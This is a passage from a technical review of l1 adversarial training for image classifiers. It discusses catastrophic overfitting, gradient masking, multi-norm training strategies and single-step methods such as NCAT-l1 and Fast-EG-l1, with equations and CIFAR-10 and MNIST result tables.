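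This is the l0 result most likely to carry over to l1, because an attack with sparse steps also has to select locations. SLIDE changes 31 values in each step, and if the gradient points to the wrong ones, resizing the changes will not help. Denser steps would reduce the risk by covering more candidates. In l0 training, a larger training budget had a similar effect and made the one-step attack's locations overlap more with those of the strong attacks, but it also made training less stable.

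But good locations matter less under l1, and SLIDE by default chooses them from scratch ten times. The l0 experiment would be easy to repeat on a collapsed l1 model. If SLIDE's perturbations fooled the model once rescaled, bad locations would not be the cause of the collapse.

### Curvature and easy features

The next explanations come from one-step l-infinity training and concern the loss as a function of the image rather than the weights. FGSM relies on this loss being close to linear. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far it departs from linearity by averaging its sharpest curvature around 100 training images. On a modified version of CIFAR-10, the curvature rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD, but under FGSM it jumped when training collapsed and ended 100 times higher. The same pattern appeared on the original CIFAR-10 images.

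They explain this difference by noting that PGD's repeated gradients respond to curvature, so training on its perturbations keeps the curvature low, while FGSM's single gradient does not reflect it. By that reasoning, ten-step SLIDE should be safe. One could reply that its sparse steps test the surface along only a few coordinates at a time and leave curvature elsewhere unchecked, but this is speculation.

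Step length alone cannot explain which models collapse. An l1 step of length $\gamma$ spread evenly over $n$ values has a Euclidean length of $\gamma/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.55 for default SLIDE and 0.25 for the less sparse version. This difference fits the idea that long steps fail on a curved surface. But the first step of l1-APGD in training has a length of 0.97, and the model trained with l1-APGD did not collapse. l1-APGD keeps the most damaging image it has found, so overshooting does it less harm.

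Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that the curvature grows because some features of the data make images easy to classify but hard to classify robustly. To test this, they added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, a different one for each class, and varied its strength $\beta$. They then trained networks with FGSM at budgets $\varepsilon$ that normally cause no collapse, such as 6/255.

The network did not use the pattern when it was much weaker than the budget. When the pattern was much stronger, it was enough on its own for robust classification. Robust accuracy fell to zero when the two were about equal. In that middle range, the pattern still indicates the class, but an attacker can nearly erase it, so a robust network has to combine it with the original content of the image.

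Swapping the patterns between classes showed that before the collapse, the network relied on both the pattern and the original image, like a PGD-trained network. Afterwards, it relied only on the pattern. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also removed from the original images everything that overlapped with the patterns, so that the network no longer had to combine the two. The curvature then stayed low, and none of the settings they tried caused a collapse.

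They conclude that combining easy and hard features makes the network more non-linear, and that this non-linearity happens to break FGSM. Once the attack fails, using the hard features no longer lowers the training loss, so the network drops them. This account explains both why the non-linearity arises and why it persists during training, and has better experimental support than any explanation of the l1 collapse.

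Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested only l-infinity and l2 perturbations, so their results provide little evidence about l1. Their closest result to the l1 failures came from ImageNet-100, a dataset of larger photographs. After an induced collapse there, PGD also failed to find adversarial examples, while AutoAttack found them. Easy features can therefore lead to gradient masking against a multi-step attack. But that network was trained on FGSM, a single-step attack, so the result does not show that such masking can develop when a network is trained on the multi-step attack itself.

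Data may matter for l1 as well, since the training method of Maini and colleagues worked on handwritten digits. But under the feature account, a network that drops its hard features should get better at classifying clean images. In the experiments of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, clean accuracy was 85.6% after the l-infinity collapse at 8/255, compared with 80.9% for PGD training. The masked l1 model of Maini and colleagues reached 73.3% on clean images, compared with 82.1% and 84.6% for two robust models they trained against all three norms. Although this is a single model and the training attacks differed, the result is the opposite of what the feature account predicts.

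Injecting patterns into l1 training would be a better test. If a collapsed l1 network still relied on the original images as much as it did before the collapse, then avoidance of learning from those images could not be the cause.

### Concentrated gradients

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, by Mehouachi and Jabari, looks for the cause in the gradient's shape. They borrow the participation ratio from quantum mechanics, where it measures how many components of a vector matter. Their version for a gradient $g$ with $d$ entries is

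$$PR_1(g)=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2,$$

which equals 1 if a single entry holds the whole gradient and $d$ if all entries have the same magnitude. For the gradient $(3,-2,1,0.5)$, it is $6.5^2/14.25$, or about 3, so roughly three of the four entries matter.

The ratio also measures how closely the FGSM step aligns with the gradient, since the cosine of the angle between them is $\sqrt{PR_1/d}$. When the gradient is concentrated in a few entries, FGSM still moves every value by the full budget, including the many whose gradient is near zero. Mehouachi and Jabari hypothesize that this mismatch causes the collapse. In their experiments, one-step training collapsed under l-infinity but not under l2, and using intermediate norms closer to l2 delayed or prevented the collapse.

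The l2 comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The l2 budget was 32/255, while an l-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an l2 norm almost 14 times as large, so the l2 run may have avoided collapse because its perturbations were small. Collapse can also happen under l2, since Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues induced it by adding patterns to the images.

Mehouachi and Jabari restrict their theory to $l_p$ norms with $p \ge 2$, so applying it to l1 is an extrapolation, and the geometry is reversed for l1. An l1 attack works well with a concentrated gradient, because a step that changes one value points almost exactly along it, and poorly with an evenly spread one. If all 3,072 gradient entries have the same magnitude, the FGSM step follows the gradient perfectly, but a step that changes 31 values has a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it, and one that changes 154 values has a similarity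 of 0.22.

If a mismatch between step and gradient causes the collapse, then l1 training should therefore collapse when gradients spread out, and denser steps should help. The SLIDE runs agree with the second prediction. The first is still open, and recording the participation ratio during default SLIDE training would test it. If the ratio fell sharply just before iteration 4,000, gradients would be concentrating rather than spreading out, which would contradict the prediction.

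## Does training against other norms at the same time cause masking or prevent it?

Training against other norms at the same time has caused masking on one dataset and prevented it on another. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, networks trained against l1 attacks alone were robust, but adding l-infinity attacks to the training led to masking. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs, early attempts at l1 training alone failed, and the best l1 robustness came from training against several norms together. The most likely reason for the difference is that the easiest defence against l-infinity attacks on MNIST also hides the gradients that l1 attacks need, and that defence isn't available for colour photographs.

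Most joint training builds on two strategies from Tramèr and Boneh. Both run a separate attack for each norm on every training image, which gives one perturbation $\hat\delta_p$ per norm $p$. The average strategy (AVG) trains on all $n$ perturbations, and the max strategy (MAX) trains only on the one with the highest loss:

$$L_{\text{AVG}}=\frac1n\sum_{p}L\big(f_\theta(x+\hat\delta_p),y\big),\qquad L_{\text{MAX}}=\max_{p}\,L\big(f_\theta(x+\hat\delta_p),y\big).$$

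The usual measure of success is union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in every norm.

### Masking on handwritten digits

Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks with perturbation budgets of 0.3 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 10 for l1. Their training attacks took 40 steps for l-infinity and 100 for l2 and l1, so a shortage of steps is unlikely to explain their results.

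The network trained only against l-infinity attacks shows the mechanism most clearly. Nearly all the filters in its first layer have tiny weights. Three have one large weight each and compute either $\max(0,\,a(x-0.3))$ or $\max(0,\,a(x-0.7))$ for a pixel value $x$ and a positive constant $a$. Most MNIST pixels are black (0) or white (1). An l-infinity attack can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so it hardly ever switches one of these filters on or off. Within that range the loss is smooth, gradients guide attacks well, and the network's 91.1% accuracy under l-infinity attacks appears to be real.

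An l1 or l2 attack can push a black pixel well past 0.3, so the zero derivative below the threshold is misleading. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two images and found that it rose in sharp steps. For both images, a gradient-free attack found an adversarial example in a direction orthogonal to the one PGD had explored.

That network had never trained on l1 or l2 attacks, so its weakness against them is expected. The jointly trained networks had trained on these attacks but still learned the same thresholds. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The Pointwise and Boundary attacks use no gradients, and the "all" columns include some attacks not shown in the table.

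| Trained against | SLIDE (l1) | Pointwise (l1) | All l1 | PGD (l2) | Boundary (l2) | All l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 66.9 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| l1 only | 78.6 | 91.6 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| l2 only | 70.4 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| All three, AVG | 66.3 | 68.6 | 53.9 | 77.7 | 64.6 | 58.3 |
| All three, MAX | 72.1 | 69.6 | 62.6 | 75.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |

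The joint networks show partial gradient masking. On the l1-only and l2-only networks, the Pointwise Attack is 13 to 19 points weaker than SLIDE, but on the joint networks the two attacks are about equally strong and break different images. Combining all the l1 attacks lowers the MAX network's accuracy by 7 points more than the best single attack does, while the difference for the l1-only network is 0.1 points. Under l2, the Boundary Attack beats PGD by 13 points on the AVG network and 16 on the MAX network.

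Union accuracy was 49.9% for AVG and 52.4% for MAX. Tramèr and Boneh describe the 52% in their introduction as accuracy under gradient-free attacks, but in their full results it is the accuracy under all attacks combined. Under individual attacks, accuracy was 60% to 70% for the gradient-free l1 and l2 attacks and 62% to 78% for the gradient attacks.

Maini and colleagues found that joint training on MNIST often led to masking. They trained many MAX and AVG networks with different settings and tested each with three gradient attacks and the Pointwise Attack. Nearly all the networks kept more than 50% accuracy under the gradient attacks alone. With the Pointwise Attack included, only 10% of the MAX runs kept more than 40%, and AVG was even more sensitive to its settings.

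Maini and colleagues had to strengthen l1 training by hand to get acceptable results. For MAX, they gave the l1 attack more restarts and stopped after four epochs, because further training favoured l-infinity robustness. For AVG, they raised the l1 training budget from 10 to 12. Both changes reduced the number of thresholding filters. However, they caution that the number of these filters does not consistently predict masking, so the thresholds explain the l-infinity network better than they explain the joint ones.

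### A trade-off that does not involve gradients

Some of the accuracy loss from joint training may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 describes a simple classification task in which no classifier's average accuracy across l1 and l-infinity attacks is better than chance.

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with high probability and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.02$, for example, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But the sum of the weak features has a mean of $200y$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

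The l-infinity attacker has a budget of $2\eta$, or 0.04 in this example, which is far too little to reverse the strong feature. But shifting every weak feature by 0.04 moves the mean of their sum from 200 to $-200$. The l1 attacker has a budget of 2, which is exactly enough to turn $x_0$ from 1 into $-1$ but can shift the sum of the weak features by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists l-infinity attacks and fails under l1 attacks, and one that relies on the weak features does the opposite.

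Combining the features does not help. Take an input with label $+1$ after the l-infinity attack. Its strong feature looks like that of a $+1$ input, and its weak features look like those of a $-1$ input. An input with label $-1$ after the l1 attack has exactly the same distribution. The classifier cannot tell these cases apart, so whenever it is more accurate on one, it is equally less accurate on the other. The same holds with the labels swapped, and so for these two attacks

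$$\text{accuracy}_{\infty}+\text{accuracy}_{1}=1.$$

Stronger attacks can only lower the total, so the average accuracy is at most 50%. A classifier that always predicts $+1$ also reaches 50%.

This trade-off lowers a model's true robustness, whereas masking only makes the model look more robust than it is. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks appear to show the trade-off without masking. Separate networks, each trained against one norm, kept 71.0% accuracy under l-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255 and 66.2% under l1 attacks with a budget of about 7.8. A single MAX network kept 65.7% and 62.5%. On the MAX network, two different gradient attacks, SLIDE and EAD, left accuracy at 63.1% and 63.0%. The gradient-free Pointwise Attack was much weaker, as expected if gradients aren't masked.

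The loss of four or five points is also much smaller than the loss in the theorem. Photographs presumably contain features that resist both kinds of attack, and Tramèr and Boneh stress that their distribution is much simpler than real data.

### The opposite result on CIFAR-10

Maini and colleagues objected that each attack in AVG and MAX searches only its own norm's threat model. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds one perturbation out of steps from all the norms. At each iteration it computes the gradient once, tries the best step $v_p$ for each norm, projects each result into that norm's threat model $\Delta_p$, and keeps the result with the highest loss:

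$$\delta_p^{t+1}=\Pi_{\Delta_p}\big(\delta^t+v_p(\delta^t)\big),\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}}\,L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_p^{t+1}),y\big).$$

They ran every method on both datasets, so the reversal is easy to see. The table shows percentage accuracy under l1 attacks with a budget of 10 for MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Training | l1 gradient attack | Pointwise | All l1 attacks |
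|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l1 only | 74.6 | 89.1 | 70.0 |
| MNIST | AVG | 66.5 | 45.4 | 39.2 |
| MNIST | MAX | 61.2 | 65.3 | 52.6 |
| MNIST | MSD | 70.4 | 70.7 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | l1 only | 69.1 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | AVG | 54.0 | 77.0 | 54.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAX | 39.5 | 63.3 | 39.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | MSD | 53.4 | 69.7 | 53.0 |

The comparison between l1-only training and AVG on CIFAR-10 is close to a controlled experiment because both used the same network and the same 50-step l1 attack. Adding l2 and l-infinity perturbations lowered accuracy under the l1 gradient attack from 69.1% to 54.0%, but raised accuracy under all l1 attacks from 7.9% to 54.0%.

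Later tests lowered the joint models' scores because the original evaluation was too weak, but they found no masking. Croce and Hein measured 46.8% for AVG and 46.5% for MSD under l1-AutoAttack. The two l1-APGD attacks alone gave the same figures, so the gradient-free Square Attack broke no additional images.

Croce and Hein's 2021 network, trained on l1-APGD alone, reached 60.3% l1 robustness. The three most l1-robust earlier models in their comparison had all been trained against several norms. Joint training had looked like the best way to get l1 robustness because the earlier l1-only runs had failed.

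### Training on the two extreme norms

AVG and MAX take about three times as much computation as training against one norm, because they run three attacks on each image. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2022) argued that the l2 attack is unnecessary and that one attack per batch is enough. Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), uses either an l1 or an l-infinity attack on each batch.

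The argument for dropping l2 attacks from training is geometric. A linear classifier that resists every perturbation in two sets also resists every weighted average of those perturbations, which together form the convex hull of the two sets. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the largest l2 ball inside the union of the l1 and l-infinity balls has a radius of about 0.22, while the largest inside their convex hull has a radius of just over 0.6. The usual l2 budget is 0.5, so a linear classifier that resists l1 and l-infinity attacks at these budgets also resists l2 attacks. Neural networks are not linear, but this prediction held up reasonably well for them. An E-AT network trained without l2 attacks kept 66.4% accuracy under them, compared with 68.7% for a network trained only on l2 attacks.

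E-AT chooses between the two norms according to how badly the model is doing on each. If $e_p$ is the recent training error under attacks in norm $p$, the probability of choosing l1 is

$$\frac{e_1}{e_1+e_\infty}.$$

The table compares ResNet-18 networks that Croce and Hein trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Accuracies are in per cent, and the time per epoch is in seconds.

| Training | l-infinity | l1 | Union | Time |
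|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 48.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 151 |
| l1 only, with l1-APGD | 22.1 | 59.5 | 22.1 | 195 |
| AVG | 40.8 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 479 |
| MAX | 45.7 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 466 |
| MSD | 44.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 306 |
| E-AT | 43.0 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 160 |

Every joint method is less robust to l1 attacks than l1-only training with a good attack. E-AT is 6.5 points less robust under l1 and 5.1 points less robust under l-infinity than the networks specialised for those norms. Tramèr and Boneh had measured a trade-off of about the same size.

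E-AT can also start from a network that is already robust in one norm. Three epochs of E-AT raised the l1 accuracy of an l-infinity-trained ResNet-18 from 7.7% to 48.7% and lowered its l-infinity accuracy by about four points. When E-AT started from an ordinary network, l1 accuracy reached only 38.5% and clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 66.6%.

Croce and Hein got the highest l1 accuracy on CIFAR-10 in their 2022 paper by training in sequence instead of jointly. They fine-tuned a very large l-infinity-robust network for three epochs on l1 attacks alone. The network reached 70.2%, almost ten points above their 2021 result, though its larger size and extra training data must account for some of that.

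*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) trains a multi-norm model that routes each input among several expert subnetworks. On CIFAR-100, it reports 28.4% l1 accuracy and 18.2% union accuracy, compared with 15.2% union accuracy for MSD. Abrupt switching between experts could itself mask gradients, so gradient-free tests matter more for such a model than for an ordinary network. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to an existing multi-norm method and reports the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an l1 budget of 12.

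*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a training scheme similar to E-AT's, sampling either l-infinity or l1 for each batch. Such training is still needed. *Auto-ART* (2026) profiled four representative models and found that the l-infinity-trained ones were consistently weakest against l1 attacks. A multi-norm version of nuclear-norm training, a one-step method, is designed to further reduce the computation needed for joint training.

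### Why the other norms might help

Besides the AVG result of Maini and colleagues, the main evidence that joint training stabilizes the l1 part comes from Croce and Hein's 2022 experiments. For AVG and MAX, they used ten-step SLIDE with its standard settings as the l1 attack. The same attack had made their l1-only training collapse a year earlier, but the jointly trained networks kept between 49% and 55% accuracy under l1-APGD.

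Croce and Hein were comparing training methods rather than studying the collapse, and they ran no l1-only SLIDE training alongside. They reported the most robust checkpoint of each ResNet-18 run, which could hide a later collapse. They reported the final checkpoint for a larger network, but trained it with a different loss, TRADES, which penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images. This loss might itself stabilise training.

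Any explanation of why joint training would prevent a collapse is conjecture. The l-infinity and l2 perturbations, which change nearly every value, may cover the dense part of the threat model that sparse l1 steps leave out. This fits the suspicion of Jiang, Liu and colleagues that sparse steps leave a model open to denser attacks. The l2 attacks probably contribute little in MAX and MSD, though. When Croce and Hein tracked which norm gave the highest loss during training, it was almost never l2, and it was l-infinity three to four times as often as l1.

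Another possibility is that the l-infinity attack keeps the gradients usable. All the attacks use the same gradient at the original image, so distorting it to defeat the l1 attack would also change the l-infinity attack and might not lower the training loss overall. Training against multi-step l-infinity attacks also keeps the loss fairly close to linear near each image, which should help an l1 attack choose the right values to change.

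The second idea could also explain MNIST. Thresholds leave gradients accurate for changes of up to 0.3 but useless for the larger changes that an l1 attack makes, so training against the l-infinity attack does not correct the gradients that the l1 attack needs. In CIFAR-10 photographs, pixel values are spread across the range from 0 to 1, so many pixels would be close to any threshold, and even a small l-infinity change would push some of them across it. This is an inference from Tramèr and Boneh's account of the digit networks, and they did not test it on photographs.

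Even on MNIST, masking depends on how the joint training is done. Croce and Hein re-tested the networks of Maini and colleagues with AutoAttack, including its gradient-free part, and l1 accuracy fell to 22.5% for AVG and 25.6% for MAX, but only to 51.0% for MSD. Croce and Hein's own E-AT networks, trained with 50 steps of l1-APGD, averaged 61.1%. That is still 16 points below l1-only training, and the published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the trade-off between norms and how much from gradients that made the training attack less effective.

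An experiment that takes fairly little compute could distinguish between the two conjectures about CIFAR-10. One network would train on default SLIDE alone, a second on SLIDE and l-infinity attacks, and a third on SLIDE and random noise as dense and as large as the l-infinity perturbations. Each network's accuracy under l1-APGD would be tracked during training. If the noise also prevented the collapse, training on dense perturbations would be enough. If only the l-infinity attack prevented it, usable gradients would be the better explanation.

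## Can a single-step attack train an l1-robust model?

A single-step attack can train an l1-robust model, although plain single-step training fails. Two modified methods, NCAT-l1 (2022) and Fast-EG-l1 (2023), produce CIFAR-10 models that keep 50% to 56% accuracy under AutoAttack at an l1 budget of 12. Ten-step training with l1-APGD scores about four to six points higher in the same comparisons. NCAT-l1 uses a different loss and raises the budget gradually, while Fast-EG-l1 takes its step in a different direction and trains at twice the test budget.

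### A penalty on changed outputs

NCAT-l1 builds on nuclear-norm training, a one-step method published in 2021 for l-infinity attacks. *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models* (Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi, 2022) adapted that method to l1.

The method handles a whole batch of images at once. Let $X$ be a matrix with one image per row, $Y$ the correct labels, and $D$ a matrix with one perturbation per row. The matrix $f_\theta(X)$ then holds the model's class scores, before their conversion into probabilities. The attack looks for the $D$ that maximises

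$$L\big(f_\theta(X+D),Y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|f_\theta(X+D)-f_\theta(X)\big\|_*$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy summed over the batch, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The first term favours perturbations that make the model's answers wrong. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, favours perturbations that change its outputs in any way.

The nuclear norm is also larger when the attack changes the scores of different images in a batch in different directions. Suppose that a batch has two images and the model has two classes. If the attack raises the score of the same class by 3 for both images, the matrix of changes has singular values of about 4.24 and 0, so its nuclear norm is about 4.24. If it raises the score of a different class by 3 for each image, the singular values are 3 and 3, and the nuclear norm is 6, even though each image's scores have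 moved equally far. With ten classes, spreading the changes evenly over all ten output directions can make the nuclear norm about 3.2 times larger than moving every image's scores in the same direction.

Once the attack has found its perturbations $D^*$, the weights change to lower a different loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L\big(f_\theta(X),Y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|f_\theta(X+D^*)-f_\theta(X)\big\|_*$$

The standard min-max formula trains the model to classify perturbed images correctly. Here the cross-entropy uses only the clean images, and the perturbed images enter only through the second term. The model therefore learns to classify clean images correctly and to keep its outputs nearly the same when an attack perturbs those images. If it does both well enough, it also classifies the perturbed images correctly.

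This loss still permits masked gradients. If the masked gradients lead the attack to a harmless perturbation, the outputs barely change and the penalty is close to zero, even when another perturbation within the l1 bound would change the outputs a lot. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues described the same problem for FGSM training.

The attack has to start from random noise because the nuclear norm has no gradient at $D=0$, where the outputs have not changed yet. It adds or subtracts a small fixed amount at each input value, computes one gradient, and takes the steepest step that the l1 budget and the box constraint allow. In every other batch, Sriramanan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero in the attack, which leaves only the cross-entropy and makes the perturbations more varied.

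### A budget that starts at zero

NCAT-l1 also trains with a curriculum, a schedule that raises the budget from 0 to 12. A ResNet-18 trains for 100 epochs, with the last ten at the full budget. At epoch $t$, the budget is therefore approximately

$$\varepsilon(t)=12\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{t}{90}\Big).$$

At epoch 45, for example, the attacker's budget is only 6. The weight $\lambda$ rises with the budget and ends at 5.

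Earlier curricula often relied on multi-step attacks, for instance by stopping an attack as soon as the model misclassified the image. A one-step attack has no intermediate steps at which to stop, but changing its budget requires no extra computation. Sriramanan and colleagues found that more elaborate schedules, such as those based on current robust accuracy, also worked. They chose the linear schedule because the others needed more tuning and were sensitive to the threat model.

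The final model's weights are a running average over training updates. With these settings, the average reaches back about 5,000 updates, or six to seven epochs, so most of it comes from the training phase that uses the full budget.

Sriramanan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models with and without the method's components. The table gives their accuracies in per cent. "Stopped early" means they kept a checkpoint from before the collapse.

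| One-step l1 training | Clean | l1 robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM, end of training | 89.9 | 0.0 |
| Random-start FGSM, stopped early | 71.8 | 32.5 |
| Nuclear norm without curriculum, end of training | 92.8 | 1.2 |
| Nuclear norm without curriculum, stopped early | 81.2 | 36.1 |
| NCAT-l1 (nuclear norm with curriculum) | 80.6 | 55.5 |

FGSM with a random start collapsed early in training, and adding the curriculum only delayed this. Nuclear-norm training without the curriculum lasted longer but collapsed around epoch 50. Nuclear-norm training with the curriculum stayed stable to the end in all five runs, each with a different random seed, and its robust accuracy had a mean of 55.5% and a standard deviation of 0.14 points. Random-start FGSM and plain nuclear-norm training collapsed in almost every run.

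The five runs are better evidence of stability than exists for most l1 training methods, but they don't show why the curriculum works. Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that training on gradually larger perturbations keeps the model's outputs smooth at every distance from the image. This would address a known problem with FGSM training, where collapsed models often resist a full-length step but fail against a shorter one.

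The curriculum might also work simply because it shortens the time spent at the full budget. NCAT-l1 trains at a budget of 12 for only ten epochs, while plain nuclear-norm training ran for about 50 epochs at that budget before it collapsed. NCAT-l1 might collapse too if the final phase lasted longer, and extending that phase to 50 epochs would be a simple test. The shorter time can't be the whole explanation, since random-start FGSM collapsed even with the curriculum. The curriculum also changes both the budget and $\lambda$, so raising them separately would help distinguish their effects.

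### What the collapsed models add to the search for a cause

Sriramanan and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss around test images throughout training. In l1 training with random-start FGSM, a one-step attack, the curvature grew by several orders of magnitude when the model collapsed, as it does in l-infinity training.

However, Sriramanan and colleagues conclude that low curvature alone is not enough to prevent the failure. Nuclear-norm training had almost the same curvature with and without the curriculum until about epoch 50, when the run without the curriculum collapsed.

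The clean accuracies fit the idea that a collapsing network drops features that are hard to learn and relies on easy ones. The two collapsed models classified 89.9% and 92.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 80.6% for NCAT-l1. But the masked l1 model of Maini and colleagues, trained with a 50-step attack, had unusually low clean accuracy, so one-step and multi-step l1 training may fail in different ways.

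NCAT-l1 also complicates the explanation that sparse steps cause the collapse. At a budget of 12, the steepest step changes about 25 values on an average image, fewer than the 31 that SLIDE changes by default. At half that budget, it changes about 13. If NCAT-l1 trains on steps this sparse and stays robust, sparsity alone is not enough to cause a collapse.

The actual perturbations may be denser than this. The main paper derives the steepest step, but its supplementary material describes multiplying the gradient by ten, adding it to the random noise and projecting the result. Some of the noise could remain after the projection and spread the perturbation over more values. Counting the changed values with the published code would show whether this happens. In either case, the curriculum prevented the collapse without making the steps denser, since a smaller budget changes fewer values.

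### NCAT-l1 against ten-step training

The table compares NCAT-l1 with ten-step l1-APGD training on CIFAR-10, using 2022 results from Sriramanan and colleagues. WideResNet-28-10 is a much larger network than ResNet-18. Accuracies are percentages, measured at the usual budget for each norm.

| Network | Training | Clean | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | l1-APGD, ten steps | 85.9 | 59.5 | 64.9 | 22.1 |
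| ResNet-18 | NCAT-l1, one step | 81.1 | 55.9 | 67.0 | 38.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | l1-APGD, ten steps | 83.7 | 61.6 | 65.1 | 30.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | NCAT-l1, one step | 80.7 | 56.1 | 68.6 | 39.3 |

On ResNet-18, the one-step model, NCAT-l1, is 3.6 points less robust to l1 attacks and 4.8 points less accurate on clean images, but it is 15.9 points more robust to l-infinity attacks, which neither model was trained on. If the attacker can choose any of the three norms, NCAT-l1 is much safer.

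The larger network raises l1 accuracy by 2.1 points for l1-APGD training but only 0.2 for NCAT-l1, so the gap between them grows to 5.5 points. The WideResNet trained with NCAT-l1 had only 50 epochs instead of 100, which may have lowered its accuracy.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of using one attack step, because NCAT-l1 also has a different loss, a curriculum and averaged weights, any of which could have improved its results. Ten-step training with the same additions might beat NCAT-l1 by more than 3.6 points. It might also match NCAT-l1's l-infinity robustness, if that robustness comes from penalising changes in the outputs.

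NCAT-l1 also works on larger photographs. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained with NCAT-l1 classified 64.9% of clean images correctly and kept 48.3% accuracy under l1 attacks with a budget of 255. Sriramanan and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained on multi-step l1 attacks. Their ResNet-50 trained against l-infinity attacks kept only 0.8% accuracy under the same l1 attacks.

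The multi-norm version, NCAT, alternates between l1 and l-infinity attacks from one batch to the next, with one attack step per batch. On CIFAR-10, its ResNet-18 reached a union accuracy of 42.6%, compared with 44.0% for MAX, which uses 30 attack steps. Increasing $\lambda$ raised NCAT's union accuracy to 43.7% but lowered its clean accuracy from 80.3% to 77.5%. Joint training reduced l1 robustness to 46.9%, as it does in other methods. Using l1 attacks in 60% of the batches instead of half recovered about two percentage points. A version that attacked every batch in all three norms took three times as much computation and reached a union accuracy of only 40.4%.

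### A Euclidean step into a larger ball

Fast-EG-l1 keeps the usual idea of training on perturbed images but changes how the attack finds them. Jiang, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*. The attack follows the whole gradient, as an l2 attack would, and then projects the result onto an l1 ball:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_{\|\delta\|_1\le\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}\Big),\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{\varepsilon},\quad \varepsilon_{\text{train}}=2\varepsilon.$$

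At a test budget of $\varepsilon = 12$, the training budget is 24 and the step has a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.46. In general, the step length is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is also the Euclidean length of the longest perturbation that the test budget permits. This is because no value can change by more than 1, so the squared changes add up to at most the sum of the absolute changes, which is at most $\varepsilon$.

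For the earlier gradient $(3,-2,1,0.5)$, with a test budget of 1 and ignoring the box, the Euclidean step is about $(0.79,-0.53,0.26,0.13)$ and has an l1 size of 1.72. This is within the training budget of 2, so the projection leaves the step unchanged, and it changes all four input values. With a training budget of 1, the projection would shrink the step to $(0.60,-0.33,0.07,0)$. A larger training budget therefore permits larger and denser perturbations.

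If the gradient entries for a CIFAR-10 image are normally distributed, this step changes roughly 770 values by an average of 0.03 each, or eight grey levels. An l1 attacker may change a single pixel value by far more, so such diffuse perturbations may not be good training examples.

Recent results suggest that spreading out an l1 perturbation only slightly weakens attacks on undefended models. When Shirian and colleagues limited the change to each value to 16 grey levels, l1-APGD succeeded on 92.7% of the images against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, compared with 96.0% without the limit. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, limits of at most 32 grey levels preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate. Adversarially trained models responded less uniformly, so these results only indirectly support training on dense steps.

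### Fast-EG-l1 and its competitors

Jiang, Liu and colleagues compared Fast-EG-l1 with l1-APGD training and six other fast methods, most of which researchers had designed for l-infinity attacks:

- FGSM-RS is FGSM with a random start.
- N-FGSM uses stronger noise and doesn't force the final perturbation back within the budget.
- ATTA reuses perturbations from earlier epochs as starting points.
- AdaAT adapts the size of the attack step.
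- GradAlign is the penalty of Andriushchenko and Flammarion that keeps neighbouring gradients aligned.
- NuAT is nuclear-norm training without a curriculum.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent and training time in hours, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues reported in 2023. The l1 budgets are 12 for CIFAR-10, 6 for CIFAR-100 and 72 for ImageNet-100.

| Training | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, ImageNet-100 | Hours, CIFAR-10 | Hours, CIFAR-100 | Hours, ImageNet-100 |
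|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD | 55.77 | 42.18 | – | 2.58 | 2.58 | – |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.27 | 38.03 | 46.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 22.11 |
| NuAT | 48.35 | 36.46 | 45.82 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 29.18 |
| ATTA | 46.57 | 33.74 | – | 0.67 | 0.68 | – |
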